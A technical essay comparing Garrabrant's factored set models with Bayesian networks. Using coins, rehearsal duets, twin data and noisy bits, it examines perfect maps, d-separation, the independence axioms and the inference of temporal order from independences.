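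One could keep both graphs and accept an independence if either of them shows it. Verma and Pearl prove that this always works if one keeps every graph that their method can produce. However, according to Pearl and colleagues, an arbitrary distribution requires an exponential number of graphs on average.

Determinism does not always rule out a perfect map. If the instrument read the first coin instead of the sum, the fork A ← X → Z would be a perfect map, because X and Z would be dependent given A. There is no perfect map when something depends on the detailed variable only through its summary, as a thermometer reading depends on the particles only through the temperature. This is common, and is probably the main reason for introducing a summary.

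The independence of A and Z given X also depends on the sum being exact. Suppose a clerk adds up the coins, writes down each of the two wrong sums with probability 0.005, and the instrument reads the clerk's figure. If A is that figure, A and Z are dependent given X. When both coins land on 1, a reading of 2 has probability 0.9 if the clerk wrote 2, but only 0.1 if the clerk wrote 1. The chain is then a perfect map, in line with Meek's theorem that almost all probability tables are faithful to their graph. The dependence would be hard to detect from data, since a thousand rounds would contain only about ten errors.

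### Histories that get all three facts right

A factored set model of the example needs three binary factors: C₁ and C₂ for the coins, and N for whether the instrument reads one too high. The set therefore has eight points. A is C₁ + C₂ and Z is C₁ + C₂ + N, so the histories are as follows.

| Given | History of X | History of A | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | C₁, C₂ | C₁, C₂ | C₁, C₂, N |
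| A = 0 or A = 2 | None | None | N |
| A = 1 | C₁, C₂ | None | N |
| Any value of X | None | None | N |

The event A = 1 restricts the coins to 01 and 10 and leaves N free, so it is a product of a part about the coins and a part about N. Within this event, N alone determines the reading. The histories of X and Z are disjoint given each value of A, and the histories of A and Z are disjoint given each value of X. Without conditioning, the histories of X and Z share both coins. The model is a perfect map for the three variables.

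The mechanical translation of the chain would not have given this result. It has one factor for X, four for A (one per pair of coins) and three for Z (one per sum), which makes 4 × 3⁴ × 4³ = 20,736 points. One of the factors gives the sum when both coins land on 1. We can set the probability of "2" in this factor to 1, and the model then fits the distribution. But given that both coins landed on 1, this factor is in the histories of both A and Z, so A and Z fail the test for structural independence. The test ignores probabilities, even zero and one. To get the independence right, the modeller has to remove the four factors for A and compute the sum by addition.

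### Six rules about independence

The argument against the 25 graphs is an instance of the intersection axiom, one of six rules that Garrabrant and colleagues use to compare independence in a distribution, d-separation in a graph and structural independence. Here R ⊥ S | W means that R is independent of S given W, in whichever of these three senses applies.

| Axiom | Rule | Probability | d-separation | Structural independence |
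|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | R ⊥ S \| W implies S ⊥ R \| W | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decomposition | R ⊥ (S, T) \| W implies R ⊥ S \| W | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak union | R ⊥ (S, T) \| W implies R ⊥ T \| (S, W) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contraction | R ⊥ S \| W and R ⊥ T \| (S, W) imply R ⊥ (S, T) \| W | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intersection | R ⊥ S \| (T, W) and R ⊥ T \| (S, W) imply R ⊥ (S, T) \| W | No | Yes | No |
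| Composition | R ⊥ S \| W and R ⊥ T \| W imply R ⊥ (S, T) \| W | No | Yes | Yes |

Weak union and contraction are easier to remember in terms of learning. Geiger and Heckerman (1993), in *Dependence and Relevance*, read weak union as the principle that learning an irrelevant fact doesn't make another irrelevant fact relevant. Contraction goes in the opposite direction. If S is irrelevant to R, and T is irrelevant to R once we know S, then S and T together were irrelevant to R before we learned S.

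To see why d-separation obeys intersection, suppose that some path from R to S or T is open given W, and that the first node on it belonging to S or T is, say, in S. The part of the path up to that node contains no node of T, so conditioning on T as well cannot block it. R and S are therefore not d-separated given T and W, and one of the rule's premises fails. (The sets have to be disjoint. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that S and T differ, which is too weak because different sets can share a node that R depends on.) The proof applies to any three nodes of a larger graph, so adding hidden common causes to the coin example would not produce the missing independence.

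Intersection holds for a probability distribution when every combination of values is possible. In the coin example, the two premises mean that P(z | a) = P(z | x) for every sum a and pair x that can occur together. If all twelve combinations could occur, every sum and every pair would have to give the same probabilities for the reading, and Z would be independent of both. Only four can occur. The pairs 01 and 10 must give the same probabilities because they have the same sum, but 00 and 11 each have a different sum, so the probabilities can differ between sums.

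Probabilistic independence can violate composition even when the conditioning is ordinary. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a message is encrypted by combining it bit by bit with a random key of fair bits. A reader learns nothing about the message from the key alone or from the encrypted text alone, but learns all of it from both. Structural independence still obeys composition here, because one of the premises fails: the encrypted text is computed from the message, so it shares the message's factors and is structurally dependent on it. Structural independence always obeys composition because the history of S and T together is the union of their separate histories, and if R's history overlaps neither of these, it doesn't overlap the union.

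Structural independence satisfies the first four axioms because, by its soundness and completeness theorem, it is equivalent to independence in all product distributions. Each of the four holds in every individual distribution, so it also holds for independence in all product distributions. The same is true of any other rule of this kind, and some of these rules don't follow from the four axioms. Pearl and colleagues report that the mathematician Milan Studený had refuted a conjecture, mentioned by Verma and Pearl, that every general rule about probabilistic independence follows from the four, and they doubt that any finite list would be complete.

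So a derivation that uses intersection may be valid for a graph and invalid for a factored set. In a Markov chain, each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, so every variable inside the sequence is independent of all the others given its two neighbours. Pearl and colleagues point out that the converse needs intersection. For example, in a sequence of four variables, variables 1, 3 and 4 might all show the same coin while variable 2 shows a different one. Variable 3 is then independent of variable 1 given its neighbours, because variable 4 determines it. But given variable 2 alone, variable 3 still equals variable 1, so the sequence is not a Markov chain. The same independences and dependences hold in a factored set with one factor per coin.

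Derivations that use composition carry over unchanged from graphs to factored sets. They can still go wrong when they start from independences measured in data. For example, someone who tested the key and the encrypted text separately, and found each independent of the message, would be wrong to discard both.

### Asking whether a variable is independent of itself

Garrabrant and colleagues state in their Proposition 5.8 that any distribution with a perfect map among graphs also has one among factored set models, but that the converse is false. Their counterexample is smaller than the coins. It has a single factor with possible answers 0, 1 and 2, and its two variables are the answer and whether the answer is above 0. Given the answer, the second variable is constant and so independent of itself. Its history is then empty, so the factored set model also implies this independence. In a graph,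 the path from a node to itself has no arrows and only conditioning on that node could block it, so no graph over these two variables shows the independence.

This is a rather weak advantage over graphs, because it depends on asking whether a node is separated from itself. *d-Separation*, by Geiger, Verma and Pearl, defines the graph test only for sets of nodes that don't overlap, which excludes that question. If we leave such questions out, the graph with one arrow, from the answer to whether the answer is above 0, is a perfect map, since the two variables are dependent. The proof also needs a small correction. It allows any distribution over the three answers, but if the answer is always 0, both variables are constant and therefore independent, even though their histories overlap. Giving all three answers positive probability fixes this.

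In the coin example, X, A and Z are three different nodes, and each independence is about separate nodes. The example therefore doesn't rely on the unusual question or the repair, and the proposition also holds under the stricter definition.

### D-separation, with a capital D

The graphs so far don't mark which nodes are exact functions of their parents. In a 1990 paper, Geiger, Verma and Pearl developed an extended test, called D-separation, for graphs that do. From its definition, D-separation seems to cover the example from Garrabrant and colleagues, although they write that it doesn't and don't explain why.

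Pearl and colleagues had already stated the rule in 1989. A path is open only if it is open under ordinary d-separation and no node on it is functionally determined by the set we condition on. In the chain X → A → Z, with A marked as deterministic, X determines A. The path from A to Z contains A, so conditioning on X blocks it, and A and Z are D-separated given X. Under the rule, X and Z are also independent given A and dependent when we condition on nothing, and all three results are correct.

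The 1989 definition of D-separation refers to all the nodes on a path, including the two ends. If it counted only the nodes between the ends, the objection would hold, because the path from A to Z has no such nodes and the rule would miss the independence. The theorem that accompanies the definition rules out this narrower reading. For a deterministic node, the modeller adds the assumption that, given its parents, the node is independent of all other variables, including later ones. Pearl and colleagues state that D-separation finds every consequence of these assumptions. One of them is that A is independent of Z given X, so D-separation must find this independence too.

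Taken literally, however, the extra condition in the 1989 wording would block every path through an observed collider, because a set trivially determines any node it contains. The rule would then wrongly treat two coins as independent given whether they match. Shachter's *Bayes-Ball* fixes this by applying the condition only to nodes that are not colliders on the path. It also allows a path to consist of a single node, so a deterministic node is D-separated from itself given its parents. This version therefore also handles the example from Proposition 5.8.

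Shachter turns the test into an algorithm that moves an imaginary ball around the graph. To find what is irrelevant to the reading Z given X, the algorithm starts the ball at Z and moves it up to A. A is marked as deterministic, so the ball continues only upward, to X, and stops there because X is observed. The ball never travels from A to A's children, so the algorithm classifies A as irrelevant to Z. Without the mark, the algorithm would treat A as an unobserved node with randomness of its own. A ball that reaches such a node from a child goes both up to the node's parents and back down to its children, so the algorithm would classify A as relevant.

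### Three coins and their pairs

There are independences that D-separation misses. Suppose K, L and M are independent coins, and three deterministic nodes, KL, LM and MK, each record the results of the two coins they are named after. Another node is a noisy reading of MK, say of how many of its two coins landed on 1. KL and LM together determine all three coins, and therefore MK, so MK is independent of its noisy reading given KL and LM.

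The graph test cannot find this. Shachter computes what a set of observations determines by starting with the observed nodes and repeatedly adding any deterministic node whose parents have all been included. Starting from KL and LM, the procedure adds nothing. It cannot add MK because MK's parents are the coins M and K, neither observed directly, and it has no step for working out parents from their children. The path from MK to its reading therefore stays open.

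In the factored set model, the factors are the three coins and the noise in the reading. Fixing KL and LM fixes all three coins, so MK then has an empty history and the history of its reading contains only the noise. These histories are disjoint, so the model shows that MK and its reading are independent given KL and LM.

This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem for D-separation, because the marks on the graph show that a node is a function of its parents but not which function. Suppose that each of the three nodes were 1 if at least one of its two coins landed on 1, and 0 otherwise. The graph and its marks would be the same. But if KL and LM were both 1, MK could still be 0, if only L landed on 1, or 1, if K and M both did. MK would then vary, and its reading would depend on it. No rule that uses only the graph and its marks could accept the independence for the original functions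 and reject it for these. Structural independence can distinguish the two cases, because a factored set model contains the functions themselves.

We could partly fix this by redrawing the graph without the coins and making MK a deterministic child of KL and LM. D-separation would then show that MK is independent of its reading given the other two pairs. But by symmetry, LM and MK also determine KL, and MK and KL determine LM. Marking KL as a function of LM and MK would require an arrow from MK to KL, which would form a cycle with the existing arrow from KL to MK. An acyclic graph on the pairs and their readings can therefore record only one of the three relations.

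The graph test is faster. Shachter proves that his algorithm takes time at most proportional to the size of the graph, so it can easily handle a few hundred coins with a deterministic sum. A factored set with one factor for each of 300 coins has 2³⁰⁰ points (about 2 × 10⁹⁰), far too many to list.

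## Four outcomes with shared causes: going back from a factored set model to a graph

Four musicians, a, b, c and d, each turn up for a rehearsal independently with probability 1/2. The programme has four duets, for a and b, b and c, c and d, and d and a, and a duet takes place only if both of its players turn up. A log records which duets took place but not who was there. The factored set model has one binary factor per musician, so it has 16 points. The observed variables are ab, bc, cd and da, each equal to 1 if that duet took place.

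Each duet takes place with probability 1/4. The duets ab and cd share no player, so their histories are disjoint and they are independent. The same is true of bc and da. Neighbouring duets share a player and are dependent. For example, if ab took place, then b was there, which raises the probability of bc from 1/4 to 1/2. Conditioning on other duets produces no further independences, so the factored set model is a perfect map.

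None of these variables is an exact function of the others, unlike the sum of two coins. Some combinations are impossible, since if ab and cd both happened, everyone was there and the other two duets happened too. But the proof below uses only which pairs are independent. The same pairs would be independent if the log got each entry wrong with some small probability, and every combination would then be possible.

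### Why no graph on the four duets works

Suppose some directed acyclic graph on the four duets is a perfect map. Since ab and bc are dependent, some path between them is open when we observe nothing. This path has no colliders, so every stretch of it is open too. It can't go through cd, because ab and cd would then be d-connected although they are independent. It can't go through da, because da and bc are also independent. The path must therefore be a single arrow, and by the same argument an arrow joins every pair of neighbouring duets.

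The path from ab through bc to cd must be blocked. When we observe nothing, only a collider can block it, so both arrows point into bc. In the same way, both arrows at each of the other duets must point into that duet. The arrow between ab and bc would then have a head at both ends, which is impossible.

A graph that satisfies the Markov condition can show either of the two independences, but not both. For example, we can draw arrows from ab and cd to each of bc and da, and another from bc to da. This graph shows that ab and cd are independent but not that bc and da are. So hidden shared factors, like determinism among the observed variables, can prevent any graph without hidden nodes from both satisfying the Markov condition and showing every independence.

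Drton and Richardson (2007), in *Binary Models for Marginal Independence*, tested a hypothesis of the same shape on 597 pairs of female identical twins. It has four independent hidden causes: a genetic factor for alcohol dependence, another for depression, and the personal experiences of each twin. One twin's alcohol dependence then has no cause in common with the other twin's depression, so the two should be independent. In the data, the first twin was alcohol dependent and the second depressed in 22 pairs, while independence predicts about 13. The opposite combination occurred in 28 pairs, against a prediction of 18. Drton and Richardson rejected the hypothesis with a p-value of 0.0003. (They count two degrees of freedom, but their test also treats the twins as interchangeable, which turns the two independences into a single condition. With one degree of freedom the p-value is about 0.00006.)

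### Giving each factor a node

If we allow hidden nodes, every factored set model has a corresponding graph. Each factor becomes a hidden root node, and each variable becomes a child of the factors in its history. The variable's table contains only zeros and ones, because those factors determine its value. For the duets, the graph is a ring of eight nodes:

$$a\to ab\leftarrow b\to bc\leftarrow c\to cd\leftarrow d\to da\leftarrow a.$$

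This graph shows exactly the right independences among the four duets. One path from ab to cd has a collider at bc and the other has one at da, so each path is blocked until we observe its collider.

The translation is always sound. The factors are independent and every other node is a function of its parents, so the joint distribution factorizes over the graph. But the graph test may miss some independences that the factored set model shows, because the graph records which factors a variable depends on but not how it depends on them. In the example of two coins X, their sum A and a noisy reading Z, both coins become parents of all three variables. A and Z are independent given X, but the path from A through the first coin to Z stays open because the test does not use the fact that X determines the coins. Even D-separation misses this independence once the factors are in the graph, although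 it finds it in the chain X → A → Z, which has only the observed variables.

The graph of the duets also loses information about conditioning on a single event. If bc took place, then b and c were both there, so ab depends only on a, and cd only on d. Their histories are then disjoint, so ab and cd are independent. If bc did not take place, ab and cd each have probability 1/6 but cannot both have taken place, so they are dependent. The factored set model can distinguish these two cases, but d-separation conditions on the variable bc as a whole, so it shows only that ab and cd are not separated.

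### Which graphs make a fair comparison

Garrabrant and colleagues require the nodes of a perfect map to be exactly the observed variables, but they allow a factored set model any number of unobserved factors. Their proposition that factored set models are more expressive therefore compares a notation that has hidden parts with one that has none. If we allow graphs hidden nodes too, the duets no longer count in favour of factored sets. The coins and their sum still do, because hidden nodes don't help there, so the remaining advantage of factored set models is how they treat exact functions.

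The factored set model is closer to the structural causal model, in which independent background variables and fixed functions determine everything we observe. Mayer applies structural independence directly to them and presents it as the counterpart of d-separation that structural causal models had lacked.

### Two-headed arrows

Statisticians can also use a mixed graph to represent the duets without hidden nodes. A mixed graph has two-headed arrows as well as ordinary ones. A two-headed arrow, a notation that goes back to Sewall Wright's path diagrams, usually stands for a hidden common cause. *A factorization criterion for acyclic directed mixed graphs* (Richardson, 2009) uses the natural extension of d-separation, in which a node is a collider on a path if the edges on both sides have an arrowhead at it. The rest of the test is unchanged. For the duets, the mixed graph is the ring ab ↔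 bc ↔ cd ↔ da ↔ ab. Every node is a collider between its neighbours, as the proof required, so the ring is a perfect map.

To translate a factored set model into a mixed graph, we can join two variables with a two-headed arrow whenever their histories overlap. The mixed graph has the same independences among the variables as the graph with a hidden node for each factor. This equivalence is a case of a result in *A New Algorithm for Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Graphical Models* (2012), which applies when no observed node has children. *A Transformational Characterization of Markov Equivalence for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) gives a construction for any graph with hidden nodes. It joins two observed nodes if no set of other observed nodes d-separates them, and puts an arrowhead at each end that is not an ancestor of the other.

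Pearl and Wermuth studied the opposite direction in *When can association graphs admit a causal interpretation?*. Lupparelli, Marchetti and Bergsma (2008) report in *Parameterizations and fitting of bi-directed graph models to categorical data* that Pearl and Wermuth showed that every graph made of two-headed arrows has the same independences as some directed acyclic graph with additional hidden nodes. According to the same paper, no hidden nodes are necessary exactly when the graph contains no chain of four nodes. The correct condition is slightly different, since the graph must contain neither a chain of four nodes nor a ring of four nodes without extra edges between them. Chains with extra edges must be allowed because four nodes that are all joined to one another contain such a chain but need no hidden nodes. The ring must be excluded separately because it needs hidden nodes but contains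 no chain of four without an extra edge.

A mixed graph keeps the factored set model's independences but may lose much of its other structure. Specifying an arbitrary distribution over four binary variables takes 15 numbers. Drton and Richardson show that the ring of two-headed arrows takes 13, while the factored set model of the duets takes only four. For example, the ring allows ab and cd to take place without bc, which the factored set model rules out.

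A graph with two-headed arrows also doesn't record how many variables share a cause. *Graphs for margins of Bayesian networks* (2014) compares one hidden cause shared by three variables with three hidden causes that each affect two of them. Both give a triangle of two-headed arrows, but the variables can all be copies of the same coin flip only if all three share a cause. If they always agreed, each variable's history would determine their common value, and so would the factors common to all three histories. With pairwise causes there are no such factors, so the value would be constant. The paper concludes that adding more kinds of edge to ordinary graphs is not enough, and uses edges that can join more than two nodes. In a factored set model, the histories already show which variables share each factor.

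Some patterns of dependence cannot be fully represented in either notation. Lupparelli and colleagues cite data on three symptoms after people took LSD, in which every pair of symptoms is close to independent. But the odds ratio between the first two is 27.3 when the third is present and 0.023 when it is absent. A two-headed graph can show only one of the three pairwise independences. A factored set model has the same limit because structural independence obeys composition, which means that a symptom structurally independent of each of the other two would also be independent of both together.

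*Mixed graphs* need not refer to hidden variables. *On statistical and causal models associated with acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2025) argues that reading them as shorthand for some unspecified larger graph is mathematically unnecessary, relies on obscure assumptions about what exists, and discourages people from thinking about their structural assumptions. A factored set model does need factors, but it has to specify what they are.

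### Matching diagrams of factors with sets of networks

In January 2024, Bostock looked for a two-way map between factored sets and Bayesian networks in *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets*. The post represents a factored set by a Venn diagram of the variables' histories. Each region corresponds to a group of variables and shows whether any factor is in the histories of exactly that group. Three variables give seven regions, but Bostock ignores the three for factors that only one variable uses. Each of the other four can be empty or occupied, so there are 16 diagrams. The 25 directed acyclic graphs on three nodes fall into 11 classes, where graphs in the same class have the same independences.

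Bostock assumes that no information is lost, so each variable determines the value of every factor in its history. Even then, the relation between diagrams and graphs is many-to-many. If the only shared factor is common to all three variables, any two variables are independent given the third, because the third determines that factor. Three different chains therefore fit, one with each variable in the middle. Two diagrams can also correspond to the same class of graphs. If every pair of variables has a factor of its own, only the fully connected graphs fit, whether or not all three variables also share a factor.

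The post therefore matches a diagram with the whole set of networks that fit it. Suppose the rehearsal log said which players came to each duet, so that no information was lost. Each pair of neighbouring duets would still need an arrow between them, and all 14 ways of directing these four arrows without a cycle would fit. No single graph shows that both pairs of opposite duets are independent, but the set as a whole does. A graph with arrows from ab and cd to the other two duets shows that ab and cd are independent, and reversing all the arrows shows that the other two are.

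Bostock later defined maps in both directions between diagrams and sets of networks. A factor shared by a group of variables is compatible with a network if some variable in the group can reach all the others along arrows without leaving the group. The first map takes a diagram to the set of all networks compatible with its shared factors. The second takes a set of networks to the fullest diagram compatible with all of them. Going from a diagram to networks and back may fill in some regions, but a second round trip changes nothing. The two maps are inverses when restricted to the diagrams and sets of networks that a round trip leaves unchanged.

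For one, two, three and four variables, there are 1, 2, 15 and 1,218 such diagrams. Bostock found the figure of 1,218 by computer, after guesses of 1,617 and 1,577. Without the restriction, there would be 2¹¹ = 2,048 diagrams for four variables. With three variables, there are 15 instead of 16 because the two diagrams with a factor for every pair merge. These two diagrams allow different distributions, because all three variables can share a coin flip only if they have a common factor. The correspondence is therefore exact for sets of networks, but it does not recover the original factored set model.

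The assumption about information is also very restrictive. The original rehearsal log violates it, because an entry that records that bc did not take place does not show who was missing. The graph with arrows from ab and cd to the other two duets implies that bc and da are independent given ab and cd. This is true for the detailed log but not for the original one. If neither ab nor cd took place, bc or da may have taken place, but not both.

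One commenter objected to Bostock's "arrow forgetting" rule, by which any distribution that fits X → Y ← Z also fits the chain X → Y → Z. Bostock's proof assumed that if X and Z are independent, they are also independent given Y. Rain and a sprinkler are a counterexample, because they become dependent once we know the ground is wet. Bostock replied that the rule holds when no information is lost, and acknowledged that this condition was much stronger than it had first seemed.

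Another comment pointed out that noise is as much a problem for Bayesian networks as for factored sets. Suppose X, Y and Z are copies of one fair coin, and three instruments each read one copy correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. If the reading of Y is 1, the reading of Z is 1 with probability 0.82. If the reading of X is also 1, the probability rises to 0.89, so the readings do not fit a chain even though the coins do. A reply noted that colliders are less fragile, since noisy readings of two independent causes are still independent. For three noisy readings of one quantity, however, only the fully connected networks fit, although the histories share just one factor.

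## A bit and its noisy copy: inferring which variable came first

Let X be a bit that is 1 with probability 0.3, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong 10 percent of the time. Someone who sees many pairs of values, but not how they arise, can estimate the probability of each of the four possible pairs.

| X | Y | Probability | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | Yes |
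| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | No |

Y is 1 with probability 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34. The networks X → Y and Y → X can both reproduce the table. For Y → X, we set Y to 1 with probability 0.34, then set X to 1 with probability 0.27/0.34 ≈ 0.79 if Y is 1 and 0.03/0.66 ≈ 0.05 if Y is 0.

### Markov equivalence

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if d-separation gives the same independences in both. By a standard theorem, this happens exactly when they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents are not joined. The chain rain → wet → slippery, its reversal and the fork rain ← wet → slippery are therefore equivalent, while rain → wet ← slippery is not equivalent to any other graph.

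Pearl's method of inferring causes from independences gets its first arrows from colliders like this one. Two variables can't form a collider, so the method can find that X and Y are dependent but not which came first. Allowing for hidden causes doesn't help. Lee and Spekkens (2015) point out in *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* that all causal structures on two observed variables, with or without hidden ones, fall into two Markov equivalence classes, depending on whether the two observed variables are causally connected.

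The table contains more information, however. Let V be 1 if X and Y differ and 0 if they agree. V is 1 with probability 0.1 whether X is 0 or 1, so X and V are independent. Y and V are dependent, because V is 1 with probability 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21, when Y is 1, and with probability 0.03/0.66, or about 0.05, when Y is 0.

If we make V a third node, the collider X → Y ← V is a perfect map, and Pearl's method then directs the arrow from X to Y. The new information comes from our choice to include V. Garrabrant's theory doesn't require that choice, because V is already one of the 15 variables, or partitions, that four outcomes allow. No graph can be a perfect map of all 15. Just adding the pair (X, Y) as a fourth node rules out a perfect map, by the same argument as for the two coins and their sum, because any two of X, Y and V determine the pair.

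### The proof that X comes first

Garrabrant starts from an orthogonality database, where "orthogonality" is his earlier word for structural independence. The database has two lists of statements of the form "A is independent of B given C", which need not cover every possible statement. A factored set model satisfies the database if every statement on the first list holds structurally in the model and every statement on the second list fails. A temporal relation follows from the database if it holds in every model that satisfies the database.

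In Garrabrant's Example 1, the possible observations are 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first list contains only "X is independent of V", and the second contains only "V is independent of itself". The second entry just rules out a constant V, because only a constant is structurally independent of itself. The dependence between Y and V follows from these two entries, so it doesn't need to be listed.

Take any model that satisfies the database, with any number of hidden factors, and write H for the history of a variable. Y and V together determine X, since X equals Y when V is 0 and is the opposite of Y when V is 1. The factors that fix Y and V therefore also fix X:

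$$H_X\subseteq H_Y\cup H_V.$$

H_X and H_V are disjoint, so all of H_X must lie inside H_Y. X and Y together determine V in the same way, so all of H_V lies inside H_Y as well. Since V is not constant, H_V contains at least one factor. That factor is in H_Y but not in H_X, so H_X is a proper subset of H_Y, and X is strictly before Y. (Garrabrant's proof prints an intersection sign where it needs the union.)

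A small model satisfies the database, so the result is not vacuous. The model has two binary factors, X and V, which equal 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. The product distribution gives the observation 10 a probability of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which matches the database, and the other three rows match too.

V is also before Y, even though we defined V as a comparison with Y. Garrabrant suggests reading the order as one of concepts as well as of time. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. We could define "bleen" to mean blue and 0, or green and 1, and describe every symbol by its number and whether it is bleen. But number and colour are the independent pair, so they come before bleen, which is built out of them.

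Garrabrant's second example adds a bit Z that depends on X and V only through Y, such as a noisy copy of Y. The database fixes the whole order here, even though the chain X → Y → Z is Markov equivalent to its reversal. Given the value of Y, X and V determine each other, which ties together all the factors in their histories. Z is independent of both given Y, so within each value of Y, Z can depend only on factors outside H_Y. Z is therefore a function of Y and those outside factors. Since Z also depends on X, changing Y must change Z for some setting of the outside factors. Every factor in H_Y can change Y, so all of them belong to H_Z. Z is not an exact function of Y, so H_Z also contains at least one factor outside H_Y, and Y is strictly before Z.

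### What the inference takes for granted

The second list of a database is safer to fill in from data than the first. By soundness, two variables that are dependent in the data can't be structurally independent. But an observed independence could be a coincidence of the probabilities, so putting it on the first list requires assuming faithfulness.

Without that assumption, Y can come first. Translating the network Y → X row by row gives a factored set with eight points, in which Y is strictly before X. It fits the four probabilities exactly. It doesn't satisfy the database, because the histories of X and V overlap. In this model, X and V are independent only because the three table entries happen to be related in a particular way. If q is the probability that Y = 1, and a and b are the probabilities that X = 1 when Y is 1 and when Y is 0, they must satisfy

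$$q^2a(1-a)=(1-q)^2b(1-b).$$

Both sides of the equation equal 0.0189 here. As in Meek's theorem, randomly drawn tables would satisfy the equation with probability zero, which looks like a strong reason to reject Y → X.

But the same reasoning counts against X → Y. If the two rows of the table for Y are unrelated, X and V are independent only when zeros and ones are miscopied equally often, which also has probability zero. X → Y is instead favoured because its coincidence has a simple explanation, namely one source of error that flips a bit regardless of its value. This is reasonable for some noisy communication lines but much less so for a medical test, whose false positive and false negative rates usually differ.

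Suppose zeros are miscopied 10 percent of the time and ones 12 percent. X and V are now slightly dependent, and the only independences left among the 15 variables are trivial ones involving a constant. A model with a single factor and four possible answers represents all of these independences correctly. In that model, X and Y have the same history, so neither is strictly before the other, and no database drawn from the data can imply that X is strictly before Y.

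### Fair coins

Now let X be a fair coin, again with a 10 percent chance of a copying error. The four probabilities become 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. Y is also fair, and V is 1 with probability 0.1 given either value of X, and also given either value of Y.

If we put both independences on the first list, the proof shows that H_X and H_Y are each a proper subset of the other, which is impossible, so no factored set model satisfies the database. The composition axiom gives the same result, since a V structurally independent of X and of Y would also be independent of the pair (X, Y), which determines V.

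Many factored set models still fit the distribution. In one, the factors are X and V, and the independence of Y and V is a coincidence; in another, the factors are Y and V, and the independence of X and V is a coincidence. If we left one of these two independences out of the database, the theorem would give a definite order, but that order would depend on which one we left out.

The graph X → Y is a perfect map of X and Y, but so is the factored set model translated from it, if we consider only those two variables. If we add V as a node, no graph is a perfect map either, because d-separation also obeys composition. The fair coin is a problem for factored sets because the theory is meant to cover every variable on the four outcomes.

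To see how special the case is, write p₀₁ for the probability that X = 0 and Y = 1, and so on. X is independent of V when the first of these equations holds, and Y is independent of V when the second does:

$$p_{00}\,p_{10}=p_{01}\,p_{11},\qquad p_{00}\,p_{01}=p_{10}\,p_{11}.$$

In the original example, the first equation holds, since both sides equal 0.0189, but the second fails, since its sides are 0.0441 and 0.0081. If all four outcomes are possible and both equations hold, multiplying the equations together gives p₀₀ = p₁₁, and then p₀₁ = p₁₀, so X and Y are both fair. By symmetry, two of the three pairs among X, Y and V are independent exactly when two of the three variables are fair. For example, if X is biased but the copy is wrong half the time, X is independent of V and of Y. No factored set model can represent this case either.

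When the coin is fair and the copy is wrong half the time, all four outcomes have probability 1/4. X, Y and V are then independent in pairs, although any two of them determine the third. Each of the set's three non-trivial factorizations implies only one of these independences, and the probabilities give no reason to prefer one factorization. Garrabrant wrote in 2021 that his theory had no reasonable way to think about this distribution. He saw it as a major obstacle to one of his aims, inferring a causal order among mathematical statements from the probabilities a reasoner gives them before it can prove them. He expected distributions close to this one to be common in that setting. A reasoner with no idea whether two unrelated statements are true might well give each combination of truth values a probability of about 1/4.

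Nearly fair coins are difficult in practice. If X is 1 with probability 0.45, V is 1 with probability 0.120 when Y is 1 and 0.083 when Y is 0. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, this difference is slightly less than two standard errors, so a test could easily miss it. If X is 1 with probability 0.49, the difference reaches two standard errors only with about 28,000 pairs. In the original example, the difference is nearly seven standard errors with 1,000 pairs.

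### Older tests of the same kind

An older family of methods assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009), in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*, extended it to discrete variables. They look for a function f and a noise variable N with

$$Y=f(X)+N,\qquad N\text{ independent of }X.$$

An additive noise model from X to Y has the form Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X. If such a model exists from X to Y but not from Y to X, the procedure infers that X causes Y. For variables with finitely many values, the addition can be cyclic, as on a clock. For two bits, this makes 1 + 1 equal to 0, and unless f is constant, N is either V, which records whether X and Y match, or its opposite. The test is then whether X is independent of V, as in Garrabrant's example. If X is a fair coin in that example, models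 exist in both directions, and the procedure returns "I do not know".

The 2016 paper *Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* considers additive noise a natural assumption when the variation comes from measuring an otherwise deterministic relation. It calls the assumption "very substantive" when applied to causal relations in general, and less natural for discrete variables than for continuous ones. The simplest case in which the assumption fails is when 0s and 1s are miscopied at different rates.

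Lee and Spekkens drop the assumption of additive noise. They let two observed bits be any functions of independent hidden bits and ask which joint distributions each choice of functions can produce. The possible distributions over two bits fill a tetrahedron whose corners are the four certain outcomes. The model with factors X and V has two free probabilities, so it covers only a curved surface inside the tetrahedron, described by the first of the two equations above. The model with factors Y and V covers the surface described by the second equation. The fair coins lie where the two surfaces cross.

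Other models constrain the distribution without making any variables independent. If each bit is the product of a shared hidden bit and a private one, the distribution must satisfy p₀₀p₁₁ > p₀₁p₁₀. Garrabrant later proposed a similar idea for factored sets. A model with n binary factors has at most n free probabilities, while a distribution over m outcomes has m − 1. When n is smaller than m − 1, the model can fit only a lower-dimensional subset of the possible distributions, so data that falls in that subset is evidence for the model even if no two variables are independent.

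Lee and Spekkens also prove that for every model in which one bit causes the other, there is a model with the same distributions in which neither causes the other. For X → Y, the second model has a hidden bit that determines X and, together with the noise, determines Y. A factored set represents both as the same model, with the hidden bit as a factor, so "X is before Y" is a weaker conclusion than the one Peters and colleagues draw from the same test, that X causes Y.

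### Computing the order

Garrabrant left open whether a computer can always decide if a temporal relation follows from a database. If the relation doesn't follow, a program can eventually establish this by checking factored set models in order of size until it finds one that satisfies the database but violates the relation. Each check is a finite calculation. If the relation does follow, the search never ends unless there is a size limit, depending on the number of possible observations, beyond which no larger model needs checking. Garrabrant had no such limit. A second program could search for proofs like the one for X and Y, but he did not show that every relation that follows has such a proof.

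Garrabrant and colleagues did not return to the question in 2024, and no later answer seems to have appeared. There also seems to be no published program that infers time from a database.

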